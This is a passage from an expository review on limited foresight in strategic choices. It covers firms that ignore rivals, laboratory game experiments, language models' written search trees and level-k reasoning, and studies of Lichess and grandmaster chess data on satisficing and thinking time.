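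The two kinds of firm behave differently in industries like the four-firm ones with expensive investment, but even there the data may not show which kind a firm is. Economists usually cannot see all of a firm's costs, so they infer some of them from its decisions by assuming it is in equilibrium. Low investment could then mean that firms ignore their rivals or that investing costs more than it seems. Similarly, Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that, without further assumptions, models of this type can fit the same decisions equally well whatever weight firms give to future profits.

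The case that oblivious firms describe real ones therefore depends mostly on plausibility. Pakes has written that the complexity of the standard approach made it "unrealistic as a model of agent behavior", and Adlakha and colleagues doubt that firms follow each of many competitors. Weintraub and his co-authors add that ignoring rivals may be the better choice if watching them is expensive. In the four-firm industries with expensive investment, a firm would waste money by spending more than about 0.3% of its value on watching rivals. But an oblivious firm is limited only in what it watches, since it still knows the long-run average of its industry and plans its investments perfectly over an unlimited future.

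Studies of what firms expect their competitors to do provide more direct evidence. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, researchers have found biased expectations in the American telephone industry, in the British and Texan electricity markets after deregulation, and among liquor sellers in Washington State after a change in the law. Biases are more likely in new markets and after changes in regulation. This fits the idea behind experience-based equilibrium, that firms judge familiar situations better than unfamiliar ones.

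Most of these studies assume that firms reason in levels, as in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. Those models don't include correct expectations as a special case, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that firms' expectations are wrong. Aguirregabiria and Magesan avoided this problem in a study of how many restaurants McDonald's and Burger King opened in Britain. They allowed each chain to have almost any expectations about the other, including correct ones, and still found biased expectations in the industry's early years.

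## Experiments on how far people and language models look ahead

In a laboratory, unlike in a real industry, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows which moves are best. The simplest experiments use games that anyone could solve with pencil and paper. Others use a board game with about 10^16 positions. In these, researchers infer how far ahead players look by fitting a model of how players search.

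### Small games that people fail to solve

Rampal tested 154 people at Ohio State University on a game he calls Avoid 9. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from an imaginary box of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. A player who faces one item must take it and lose, so a player who faces two, three or four can win by leaving one. A player who faces five must leave two, three or four, so five is also a losing position, and by the same reasoning so is nine. The second player can therefore always win by removing 4 minus the number the first player just took.

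Rampal had 74 of the participants play 12 rounds among themselves while the other 80 played an unrelated bargaining game. He then mixed the groups for eight more rounds. The table shows how often players who could have forced a win made a move that gave up that chance.

| Items left | First group, first four rounds | Second group, first four rounds | Everyone, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.1% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
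| 7 | 35.4% | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 20.8% | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

Even beginners almost always found the winning move when four or fewer items were left. Missing a forced win early but finding it late suggests limited foresight rather than beliefs about the opponent. Random error could produce a similar pattern, though, because an early mistake matters less if the opponent may later make a mistake too. Rampal therefore compared the probabilities that several models assigned to the recorded moves, and his limited-foresight model did better than level-k and quantal response models.

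Players improved quickly with practice. In the first group, 36.5% of players made mistakes as second player in the first two rounds, but only 5.4% did so in the last two rounds before the groups mixed. Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) found in *Experience and insight in the race game* that people learn to solve such games backward from the end and can apply the method to a related game. Mantovani (2012) reports in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions* that the players in that study discovered the losing positions one at a time, starting with the one nearest the end.

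Small changes in the rules can make these games much harder. Levitt, List and Sadoff had chess players take turns adding numbers in a race to a total of 100, with a limit of 9 per turn in one version and 10 in the other. The totals to aim for are 10, 20, 30 and so on in the first version, and 1, 12, 23 and so on in the second. The players' results in the two versions were very different.

### A small prize on the way

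A player who solves only the end of a game might be looking a few moves ahead from the current position, or reasoning back from the end and stopping partway. Mantovani designed a race game to distinguish these two kinds of reasoning. Two players start at 1 and take turns adding a number from 1 to 6, and whoever reaches 66 wins a prize of 100. A player can force a win by landing on 3, 10, 17 and every seventh number after that.

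In one version, reaching 40 also earned a prize of 30. A player who takes this small prize gives up the large one, because the opponent can then move to 45, one of the winning totals. A player can see this by reasoning back from 66, but one who looks only a few moves ahead will notice the small prize first.

A confident player might also aim for 40, hoping to win both prizes if the opponent made a mistake later. Mantovani therefore let players announce at any time which prizes they would win. A correct announcement paid more the earlier it was made, and a wrong one cost 15.

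Most players worked out how to win the small prize before the large one, and they announced the prizes in that order. They moved quickly until the total came close to a prize, thought for much longer there, and sped up again once it was clear who would get it. Most played as if they looked two to four plies ahead, and only a few came close to equilibrium play. Mantovani, in *Limited backward induction*, later also concluded that most players reason only about nearby positions. Klein Teeselink and colleagues found something similar on television, where the stakes were much higher and many contestants considered only how to beat the next contestant.

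Limited lookahead may also explain some offers that look generous. In an experiment by Johnson and co-workers, two people divide $5. If the second player refuses the first offer, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second player makes an offer. If the first player refuses that, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and the first player makes the last offer. By backward induction, the first player would keep nearly all of the final $1.25, so the second player would have to offer about that much in the second round and would keep the other $1.25. The first player should therefore open with an offer of about $1.25.

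People offered 2.10 on average, and 1.84 when they played a robot and had no reason to be kind. Mantovani considers a first player who looks ahead only to the second round and assumes the final round's 1.25 is worth half that amount to each player. This player expects the second player to offer about 0.63 and keep 1.87, so offers 1.87 at the start, very close to the 1.84 people offered robots. But Mantovani already knew the results, and other ways of valuing the final round would have given other predictions.

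### Playing a weaker opponent

The centipede game is a poor test of lookahead, since players may pass because they are kind or expect kindness in return. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that people changed their strategy when they faced a student instead of a chess expert. They attributed this to beliefs about the opponent's rationality, but players may also have expected students to be more cooperative. Levitt, List and Sadoff found that higher-ranked chess players did much better in the races to 100, but ranking made no such difference in the centipede game.

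How the experimenter presents the payoffs also matters. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, showed people the same centipede game in three ways. Players kept passing longer when they had less information about the payoffs.

Avoid 9 has one winner, so its players have no way to cooperate. Rampal paid 500 points for winning as first player, 200 for winning as second player and 50 for losing. Before each game both players said which side they wanted, and a random draw decided whose choice counted. The first player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. If the chance of that is p, choosing to go first is worthwhile when

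500p + 50(1 − p) > 200,

which means p > 1/3.

In the first round of training, 78.4% of the first group chose to go first. By the last round, when they knew that their opponents understood the game, only 2.7% did. Many went back to choosing first when Rampal told them that their opponent was a beginner. In the first two mixed rounds, the gamble of going first against beginners earned 216 points on average, compared with 194 for going second. As the beginners learned, going first lost this advantage and the trained players stopped choosing it. They were not going first out of generosity, because they took the win all 15 times that an opponent's mistake gave them the chance.

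In a second experiment, with 102 other people and 13 items, nobody told the trained players which opponents were beginners. Instead, before each game, they saw how their opponent had just done against a computer that never made mistakes. They chose to go first more often against opponents who had lost to it. They could therefore judge an opponent's skill from a single game, although this game gave an unusually clear signal because only perfect play could beat the computer.

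Players in losing positions tended to remove one item, which keeps the opponent as far from the end as possible. With nine items left, this makes sense against someone with limited foresight. But players also did it with five left, which none of the models Rampal tested can explain.

Players can also depart from backward induction because they doubt that others will follow it. *A Note on Disbelief in Others regarding Backward Induction* (2017) used a modified race game to separate players' own failures to reason backward from their doubts about whether others could do so. Players changed their behaviour when their result depended on others who might fail to reason backward.

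### Four in a row

Small games limit how far ahead anyone can usefully look. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied a game with far more room for planning. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

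Their model of a player combines an evaluation function with a search. For the player about to move, the value of a position is

V = w₀ × centre + Σᵢ wᵢ × (C × ownᵢ − otherᵢ) + noise.

The centre term measures whose pieces are closer to the middle of the board. The sum covers four patterns: two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. ownᵢ and otherᵢ are the number of times pattern i appears for the player and the opponent, and wᵢ is its weight. C lets the player's own patterns count for more, since the player about to move can win at once with a line of three and can still block the opponent's.

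To choose a move, the model goes through the following steps:

1. It overlooks some of the patterns on the board at random, which represents lapses of attention.
2. It finds the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and adds every legal move at the end of that line.
3. It scores the new positions and drops any that are much worse than the best of them.
4. It works the scores back to the current position by backward induction.
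5. It stops with a fixed probability, or returns to step 2.

Suppose Black's most promising move has a value of 2.3. The model adds White's replies and finds one that lowers the value to 0.3. If another of Black's moves now looks better, the search turns to that one. The model therefore searches some lines much further than others, unlike Shannon's search to a fixed depth. Dropping weak-looking moves saves work, but it can make the model miss a win.

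The model has ten adjustable parameters, including the pattern weights, the chance of overlooking a pattern and the chance of stopping the search. The researchers chose the values that best fitted each person's moves. They estimated planning depth as the length of the sequence of moves that looked best for both sides when the model's search stopped. They could not observe this sequence directly, so the estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

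Van Opheusden and colleagues' model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves of 40 people in games that the researchers had not used to fit its parameters. It predicted moves better than versions without the search or the lapses of attention. When 30 people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and judged whether humans or the model had played them, they were right only 55.4% of the time.

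The researchers also tested the model against people's thinking times and eye movements. People took longer over positions where the model built a larger search tree (average correlation 0.35). When ten people played while a camera tracked their eyes, the squares they looked at tended to be the ones the model considered (correlation 0.54). Branches of the tree up to seven moves long contributed to this match. These correlations are moderate, but they support the idea that people search, since a player relying only on a good sense of position would have no reason to look at squares that matter several moves later.

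### What practice changes

To see the effect of practice, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play for five sessions. The players' estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, from roughly 5 to 6. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about 63% against an opponent at their starting strength. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players didn't get better at weighing the patterns.

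The players also moved faster in later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from thinking longer. One possible reason is that they had learned to take in positions more quickly. In a memory test, 19 of the practised players and 19 newcomers saw positions for ten seconds and then tried to rebuild them. The practised players were better specifically at restoring the patterns the model uses.

Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile phone version who had played at least 100 games, strength and estimated depth also rose with experience. These users started out worse than the laboratory players at weighing the patterns, but improved at that too.

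In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Their estimated depth rose by about 0.6 plies between the shortest and longest limits, as expected if it measures how much a player computes. But they did not play better with more time, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns.

### Games people have never played

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how people approach a game for the first time, whereas players in the previous experiments had many chances to learn one game. They invented or adapted 121 games in which players try to make lines on a grid. The games varied in board size, the length of line needed and other rules. In some, one player could win only with diagonal lines, and in others completing a line meant losing. More than 1,000 people took part in four experiments.

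Their model, called the Intuitive Gamer, looks one ply ahead and scores each possible move as

2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂) + 2^(1 − d).

Here n₁ is the length of the longest line the move would make that could still win, plus one if the move wins the game. The value n₂ is the length of the line the opponent could have made on the same square, minus one half unless that line would have won. The distance from the centre of the board, d, runs from 0 to 1.

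If a player needs four in a row to win, completing the line adds 32 points to a move's score, blocking the opponent's fourth piece adds 16, making three in a row adds 8, and blocking a line of three adds about 5.7. The model chooses among the moves using the logit formula with λ = 1.

To evaluate a new game, the model simulates several complete games between two such players and averages the results. In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of new games and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the first player's expected payoff, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

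| Model | Share of the variance in people's judgments explained |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 81% |
| Intuitive Gamer without random choices | 53% |
| Search about five plies deep | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs | 60% |
| Random moves | 47% |

People's judgments vary so much that no model could be expected to explain more than about 82% of the variation, so the Intuitive Gamer comes close to the maximum. The researchers estimated how many games each person imagined from how much people disagreed. Answers would vary widely if each person imagined only one game and would nearly all agree if each imagined hundreds. About six games per person matched the observed disagreement.

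Collins and colleagues also studied actual play by having 302 people play each other, once per game. The Intuitive Gamer predicted their 9,892 moves better than the deeper search did, giving each move about 1.7 times as high a probability on average. It predicted moves best in 37 of the 41 games. It did worse in tic-tac-toe, which most people already know, and in some games where completing a line loses.

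The Intuitive Gamer, which looks one ply ahead, examines about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper search, but its estimates still follow the true values of the games reasonably well. Looking one ply ahead is therefore a sensible choice for someone who doesn't yet know whether a game is worth more thought. Near the end of games, models that searched further did about as well as the one-ply model. This resembles the race games, in which people reasoned well only near the end.

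All the new games involved lines on a grid, so participants were new to the rules but not to the type of game. Collins and colleagues leave open whether the results would apply to chess or Go.

### Why one study finds one ply and the other finds five

Experience explains part of the difference between the two studies. Participants played each game once in the study by Collins and colleagues, but played four-in-a-row for about three and a half hours in the practice experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues. However, the second group's estimated search depth under the model was already about five plies in the first session, and practice added only about one more.

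Much of the remaining gap comes from how each model counts depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice is settled, which real players have less reason to do. When the researchers changed the model to stop once further search was unlikely to change its decision, its estimates of depth fell. They could not tell from moves alone exactly when people stop, but estimated depth rose with skill under a range of stopping rules. The model also adds noise at every step, so the far end of a five-ply line is only a rough prediction.

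A player with better evaluation rules generally needs less search depth to find the same move. The Intuitive Gamer looks one ply ahead, but it has a rule for blocking the opponent's lines, which partly substitutes for searching a second ply. A player who follows such a rule and one who works out the opponent's next move will both block a line of three, so an observer cannot tell from that move which of them searched further.

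An absolute depth such as "five plies" depends on assumptions about the player's rules and stopping point, so estimates of depth from moves are most useful for comparing players under the same model. The findings that people look further with practice and with more time rest on such comparisons. Van Opheusden and colleagues analysed the mobile phone games in blocks of 20, so their analysis doesn't rule out a real jump in depth within a person's first 20 games.

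### Language models that write out their plans

Researchers have to infer a person's search, but many language models write theirs down before they move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play 1,404 games of four in a row against each other. They could study the reasoning of only 14 models, because the companies behind the others publish just summaries. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 pieces of written reasoning into search trees. In a check of 140 of them, GPT-5's tree matched a person's in depth 98.6% of the time and in every move 75% of the time.

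The average depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 plies across models, with a mean of 1.8. Models that wrote out larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often when it was allowed to reason for longer, with nothing else changed. But the benefit came from breadth, the number of first moves considered. Among models of equal breadth, those that looked deeper did not win significantly more often.

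Chen and colleagues then tested whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees by comparing two ways of predicting the chosen move. The first worked the values back from the end of every line, as van Opheusden and colleagues' model does for people. The second scored only the position right after each first move, and it predicted better for every language model they analysed. When only one method was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

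They also deleted parts of the written reasoning of three models and had each model choose again.

| Text deleted | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move except its immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |

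The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, since deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changes which move is chosen. The analysis of the move's immediate consequences is the part that matters, because restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced the changes by at most a further 2.1 percentage points.

This is better evidence than a correlation between text and moves, but it doesn't rule out all use of deeper planning. A model may examine a long line and then write that the first move "looks strong". Deleting the line leaves that verdict, which keeps whatever the model learned from looking ahead. A model may also do some calculation without writing it down. The experiment therefore shows only that the models did not need to reread their deeper analysis to make the same choice. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if a model often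 misjudges them, which is the problem behind lookahead pathology.

The language models' 1.0 to 3.5 plies are not directly comparable with the 4 to 6 that van Opheusden and colleagues found for people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The figure for language models is the depth of the tree they wrote down, while the figure for people comes from a model fitted to their moves. A person describing their thinking aloud might well mention only a few plies. It is more informative that stronger human players had greater estimated depth, whereas breadth mattered for how well language models played. The language model results cover models from 2025 and earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

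### Language models reasoning about an opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested how many levels deep language models can reason about another player, as in the level-k models. The games have no tree to search.

Many games can't be used to measure a player's level of reasoning, because players at different levels choose the same action. Suppose two people each claim items from a shared pool, and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-1 player claims everything that a level-0 player leaves. A level-2 player claims everything that the level-1 player leaves, which is what the level-0 player claimed, so an observer can't distinguish level 0 from level 2 by the claims.

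Zhang and Sarkar used four games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action, with one exception at the tenth level. In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. In a game for five players arranged in a ring, the right answers are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, so a model cannot find them just by subtracting 3 each time.

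They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the model received a description of how sophisticated its opponent was. In the other, the model had to work this out from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained random errors. The table shows the range of correct answers across the four models, using the past moves with the fewest errors.

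| Game | Told the opponent's level | Given 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for money | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When told the level, three of the models were usually right, even at levels far beyond the four or so that people reach in similar experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, mostly because it stopped one level short when the level was higher than 4, though its individual steps were usually correct. This condition measures whether a model can follow a chain of reasoning of a given length, not how far it would reason without being told the level, which is what the experiments on people measure.

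The condition with past moves is closer to that, and performance varied widely between games. Most wrong answers in the auction were only one level off, while hardly any were close in the game of dividing a sum. Some of the models' errors had little to do with depth. Against the most sophisticated opponent in the money game, they often identified the opponent's level correctly in their reasoning and then asked for 70, the level-0 amount, when the right answer was 50.

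Written reasoning and actions nearly always agreed when the models knew the opponent's level, but often disagreed when the records of past moves were noisier. Zhang and Sarkar checked this agreement by comparing what a model said it expected of its opponent with what it then did. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not delete any of the reasoning to see whether the action changed, so a model that chose its action first and then wrote a matching explanation would pass their check.

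## What recorded chess games show

The people in those experiments played games new to them or practised for a few hours. Chess players often have years of practice, and chess websites publish millions of their games, including the time spent on each move. These records are relevant to two ideas from earlier sections, satisficing and the value of computation.

To study mistakes, researchers need to know which moves are bad. Computers have solved chess endgames with up to six pieces on the board, kings included, by working back from checkmate. Tables hold the result of almost every legal move in these endgames, so anyone can check for certain whether a move wins, draws or loses against best play. In other positions, researchers rely on grades from programs such as Stockfish, which play far better than any human. The programs usually grade in pawns, so +1 means an advantage of about one pawn.

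### Good enough or best?

In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) used solved endgames to test whether players satisfice or maximise. In their model, a player scores each move they examine by estimating its value, with errors that tend to be larger for more complex moves. A satisficer examines the moves in random order and plays the first one that reaches a minimum acceptable score, or the last one if none does. A maximiser scores all or some of the moves and plays the one with the highest score.

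Suppose a position offers three winning moves, A, B and C, each worth 10. At first all three are simple, and the player's score for each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 9 and 11. Then A becomes more complex, so that its score can fall anywhere between 5 and 15. The satisficer accepts any score of 8 or more.

| Player | Plays A | Plays B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind, when A is simple | 33% | 67% |
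| Satisficer, when A is complex | 23% | 77% |
| Maximiser, when A is complex | 47% | 53% |

A satisficer who looks first at the complex move A rejects it three times in ten and moves on to B or C. A maximiser plays A whenever its score comes out highest, and larger errors make that more likely. Salant and Spenkuch prove that the two kinds of player always differ in this direction, so they can be told apart by how often they choose the other winning moves. The result requires the maximiser to compare at least three moves, because with two equally good moves a larger error is as likely to make A look worse as better.

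They define a move's complexity as the size of the game tree that follows it. They could not compute that size for billions of moves, so they used two stand-ins. One is the distance to mate, the number of moves until checkmate if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. The other is the number of replies the opponent has.

The data cover about 227 million choices by 237,232 players on Lichess, a free chess website, between 2013 and 2020. Every position had at least one winning move and at least one that drew or lost. The data exclude each player's first 1,000 endgame moves from winning positions, so all the players were experienced. On average, about 15 of 21 legal moves won, and players chose a move that didn't win 6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Players went on to win 31% of games after such a mistake and 74% after a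 winning move.

For each extra move in a winning move's distance to mate, players chose it about 0.8 percentage points less often. They chose losing moves slightly more often as these became more complex, which also fits satisficing, since a large error can lift a bad move above the minimum. In the test that separates the two models, each extra move in one winning move's distance to mate made players choose the other winning moves about 1.5 points more often. A maximiser would have chosen them less. (This test leaves out positions with only one winning move, so the two figures need not match.)

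The result had the same sign in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, in positions where every winning move was at least 50 moves from mate, and in games where each player could expect at least 25 minutes. Salant and Spenkuch also tested each of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 recorded choices separately. The estimates pointed towards satisficing for more than 97% of these players, and the test rejected maximising for more than 80% at the 5% level.

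A maximiser who likes to win quickly could produce the same pattern, since such a player would turn to the other winning moves when one win becomes longer. To rule this out, Salant and Spenkuch compared moves with the same distance to mate but different numbers of replies. Moves that allow more replies tend to win sooner, because the opponent has more ways to go wrong, so a player in a hurry should prefer them. Instead, each extra reply to one winning move made players choose the other winning moves about 0.5 percentage points more often.

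### Do complex moves cause more errors?

In an online experiment with 3,966 chess players, Salant and Spenkuch tested the model's assumption that people misjudge complex moves more often. Each player saw up to 25 endgame positions with one legal move highlighted, and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether it won, drew or lost. Correct answers earned tickets in a raffle for gift certificates. The players misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves, compared with the two-thirds expected from guessing. The error rate rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra move to mate and 0.4 percentage points for each extra reply.

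Participants judged moves rather than choosing between them, so the experiment supports the assumption about errors regardless of how players choose. The support is weaker for the number of replies, which the answer to the objection about quick wins depends on. Among Lichess users alone, the effect of the number of replies was too small to distinguish from zero once the researchers compared moves in the same position and allowed for distance to mate.

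The test also rejects only maximisers who consider moves regardless of complexity and whose scores for complex moves are noisier but not lower on average. It seems plausible that some chess players overlook complicated wins and pick the best of the rest, or give lower scores to moves whose consequences they can't work out. Either habit would also make them switch to the other winning moves.

The players took an average of 1.7 seconds per move. Stopping early is also unusually sensible in these positions, since no move can be better than a winning one. The result may not carry over to the middle of the game, where a player who stops at a good move may miss a much better one.

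### When players stop to think

A player who has not yet found a satisfactory move must decide whether more thought is worth the time. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured what thought was worth in about 12.5 million Lichess games from 2019. They had Stockfish choose a move after searching one ply and again after searching 15, and converted its grades into chances of winning, ignoring the clock. The value of computation in a position is then

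U(move chosen after 15 plies) − U(move chosen after 1 ply),

where U is the chance of winning according to the 15-ply search. If both searches choose the same move, the value is zero. In one of their examples, the one-ply search takes a pawn with the queen. The deeper search finds that this lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so the value is high.

At all 11 time limits studied, players thought longer where the value was higher. When the value rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, players spent about 0.7 seconds more on a move in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds more in ten-minute games. Each further increase in value added less time than the one before. Stronger players matched their time to the value more closely, but the difference was modest.

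Players can't know in advance what a search will find, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the value a player might expect from searching. They treated the result of searching each of the five most promising moves as uncertain, with an average equal to the move's one-ply grade. Suppose two moves appear to have 60% and 58% chances of winning. Checking both before choosing is worth about 4.7 percentage points on average if a search typically shifts each figure by 10 points, but only about 0.05 if it typically shifts them by 1 point.

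This expected value predicted thinking times better than the actual value did. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when the deep and shallow searches chose the same move. However, Russek and colleagues based each move's uncertainty on the difference between its one-ply and 15-ply grades, so their estimate still uses information a player doesn't have.

They measured the cost of thinking from the same games. For each combination of time left and position, they counted how often the player went on to win. Call this V(T, U), where T is the time left and U the strength of the position. Thinking for t seconds to improve the position by Δ is worthwhile as long as

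V(T − t, U + Δ) ≥ V(T, U).

The disadvantage of a pause grows faster than its length, and it is greater when less time remains. A player who followed this rule would produce the main patterns in the data, including the levelling off and the longer pauses in slower games.

The players follow the rule only approximately. Under the rule, a player speeds up steadily as the clock runs down, but the real players were slowest in the middle of their allotted time and faster at both ends. They also moved at different speeds in games with different time limits, even with the same time left and the same value of computation. Russek and colleagues suggest that people may know their opening moves in advance, which would explain the fast start, and may use a typical thinking time for each kind of game.

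### Too slow when time is short

Players can think longer when it helps more and still spend the wrong amount of time on each move. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) compared the benefit of an extra second of thought with the harm of having one second less later in the game. If players divided their time optimally, the two would be equal, because otherwise they could do better by moving faster or slower.

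Howard used how often players won with different amounts of time left to estimate how much using up time hurts their chances, much as Russek and colleagues did. The gain from thinking longer is harder to measure, because players think longer about harder positions. Howard therefore matched moves by the same person, at the same turn and with similar computer grades, in games with different time limits, such as three and five minutes. The longer limit gives the player a reason to think longer that has little to do with the position. Each extra second helps less than the one before, so comparing a game with a shorter one overstates the gain from the last second spent, and the gains below are upper limits.

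| Time per player | Gain from one more second (points of winning chance) | Cost of one more second (points of winning chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 minute | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 minutes | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10 minutes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In 30-second and one-minute games, even the upper limit on the gain from thinking longer is well below the loss from having less time left, so players were thinking too long. The difference in three-minute games could easily be chance, and the difference in five-minute games is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Howard roughly estimates that players spent 40% too long on their moves in the 30-second, one-minute and five-minute games.

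Weaker players accounted for much of this. For the least skilled fifth in the fastest games, the loss was three to six times the estimated gain, while Howard could not detect any departure from the optimum among the most skilled fifth. Most of the clear failures came when little time remained. Weaker players did speed up in faster games, but by less than an optimal player would. This agrees with the finding by Russek and colleagues that players think longer when computation is more valuable, and that more skilled players do so more strongly.

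Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when a player's time runs low, which in one-minute games means ten seconds left. After the beep, players moved faster and made bigger mistakes, and weaker players reacted more strongly. Howard considers this an improvement because the time saved was worth more than the quality lost, although he can't rule out that some players then rushed too much. If a simple reminder changes how people use their time, they were probably not using it optimally before.

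### Why slow moves are often worse

In professional games the pattern appears to be the opposite, with players more often wrong on the moves they think about longest. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) covers 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games played between 2014 and 2017. Both players in each game had at least two hours on the clock and an Elo rating of at least 2,500, a level required for the title of international grandmaster. The study excludes each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often prepare in advance.

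The players averaged 2.7 minutes per move and chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 56.5% of the time. For each extra minute they spent, they were 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose it.

Slow moves can have a lower success rate than fast ones even when thinking improves play, because players may spend longer on hard positions. Suppose a player finds the best move in easy positions 90% of the time after one minute and 95% after five, and in hard positions 40% after one minute and 50% after five. If the player spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones, the recorded success rate will be 90% for fast moves and 50% for slow ones.

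Sunde and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by counting how many positions Stockfish had to search to look 24 plies ahead and measuring how much better its best move was than its second best. After they controlled for both measures and the time left, an extra minute of thought was still associated with a 1.6-percentage-point lower chance of finding the best move. Neither measure fully captures how hard a position is for a person, so some differences in difficulty remain uncontrolled.

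Howard could separate the two effects in faster games. In three-minute and five-minute games on Lichess, each extra second of thought was associated with a move 0.02 to 0.04 pawns worse. But when he counted only the extra time players took because of the longer limit, each second improved the move by about 0.03 pawns. The study of professionals has no such comparison, so it doesn't show that their long pauses hurt their play, or how much the pauses helped.

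Sunde and colleagues explain their result with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or another builds up, with random noise, until the player has enough to decide. When the evidence is clear, the player decides quickly and is usually right. Slow decisions are mostly those in which the evidence stayed unclear, so they are more often wrong, even though more evidence always helps.

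Professionals also took longer when the two best moves were nearly equal, even though choosing the worse one does little harm. They had to find out that the moves were nearly equal, whereas a large gap often makes the best move easy to spot.

The same researchers, Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, had earlier compared professionals with a version of Stockfish limited to 12 plies, which played at roughly the professionals' level (*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, 2020). They graded both with a 21-ply search. If a person and the weaker program make the same mistake, the position may be hard for anyone with limited calculation. Differences between them reveal something particular to people.

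People and the program did equally well on about 60% of the moves. With little time left, people differed from the program more often and did worse. When they moved quickly, they also differed more often but tended to do better, which Zegners and colleagues attribute to intuition and experience. The easy-position explanation also applies here, because players move fast when they recognise the right move, and a position that is easy for an experienced person may still need more than 12 plies of search.

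Players who were ahead tended to do worse than the program, and those who were behind tended to do better. Some of the apparent mistakes by players who were ahead may have been deliberate. Someone with an extra rook can give up half a pawn's worth of advantage to reach a simpler position and still win.

### What the records leave out

A computer grade estimates a move's value when both sides play well afterwards. It leaves out the value of setting a trap that a human opponent will probably miss, or of reaching a simple position that a tired player can manage. Howard found that adding whether a move captured a piece or gave check hardly improved his predictions of who would win, once he had included the computer grade and the clocks. A large error from those two features is therefore unlikely, but other kinds of difficulty are harder to measure. Only the endgame tables avoid this problem,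 and even there a losing move may be a good practical choice if every move loses.

Russek and colleagues also use Stockfish's one-ply search to represent a person who hardly thinks at all. Stockfish evaluates positions with a trained neural network, so its one-ply evaluation may resemble a strong player's first impression more than a beginner's. This could have created the link between skill and how closely players match their time to the value of thinking. The link remained when the researchers replaced the one-ply search with a program trained to imitate weaker players.

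None of these groups represents people in general. Salant and Spenkuch studied experienced Lichess users and found broadly similar results in a much smaller set of international tournament games. Howard studied people who played at several speeds, and used only games that someone, usually one of the players, had reviewed by computer. He expects the general population to divide its time even less well, since the weaker players in his data did worse than the stronger ones. Chess is also easier to learn from than most decisions because it has clear rules and quick results.

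Game records show which move a player made and when, but not what the player considered. A strong move may come from a long calculation or from memory of a similar position. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) raise this difficulty in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of 84 groups of chess studies. They found far fewer studies of planning, or of how players judge their own thinking, than of how players evaluate positions and choose moves. The laboratory experiment that tracked eye movements came closer to observing thought, but it had ten participants instead of thousands.

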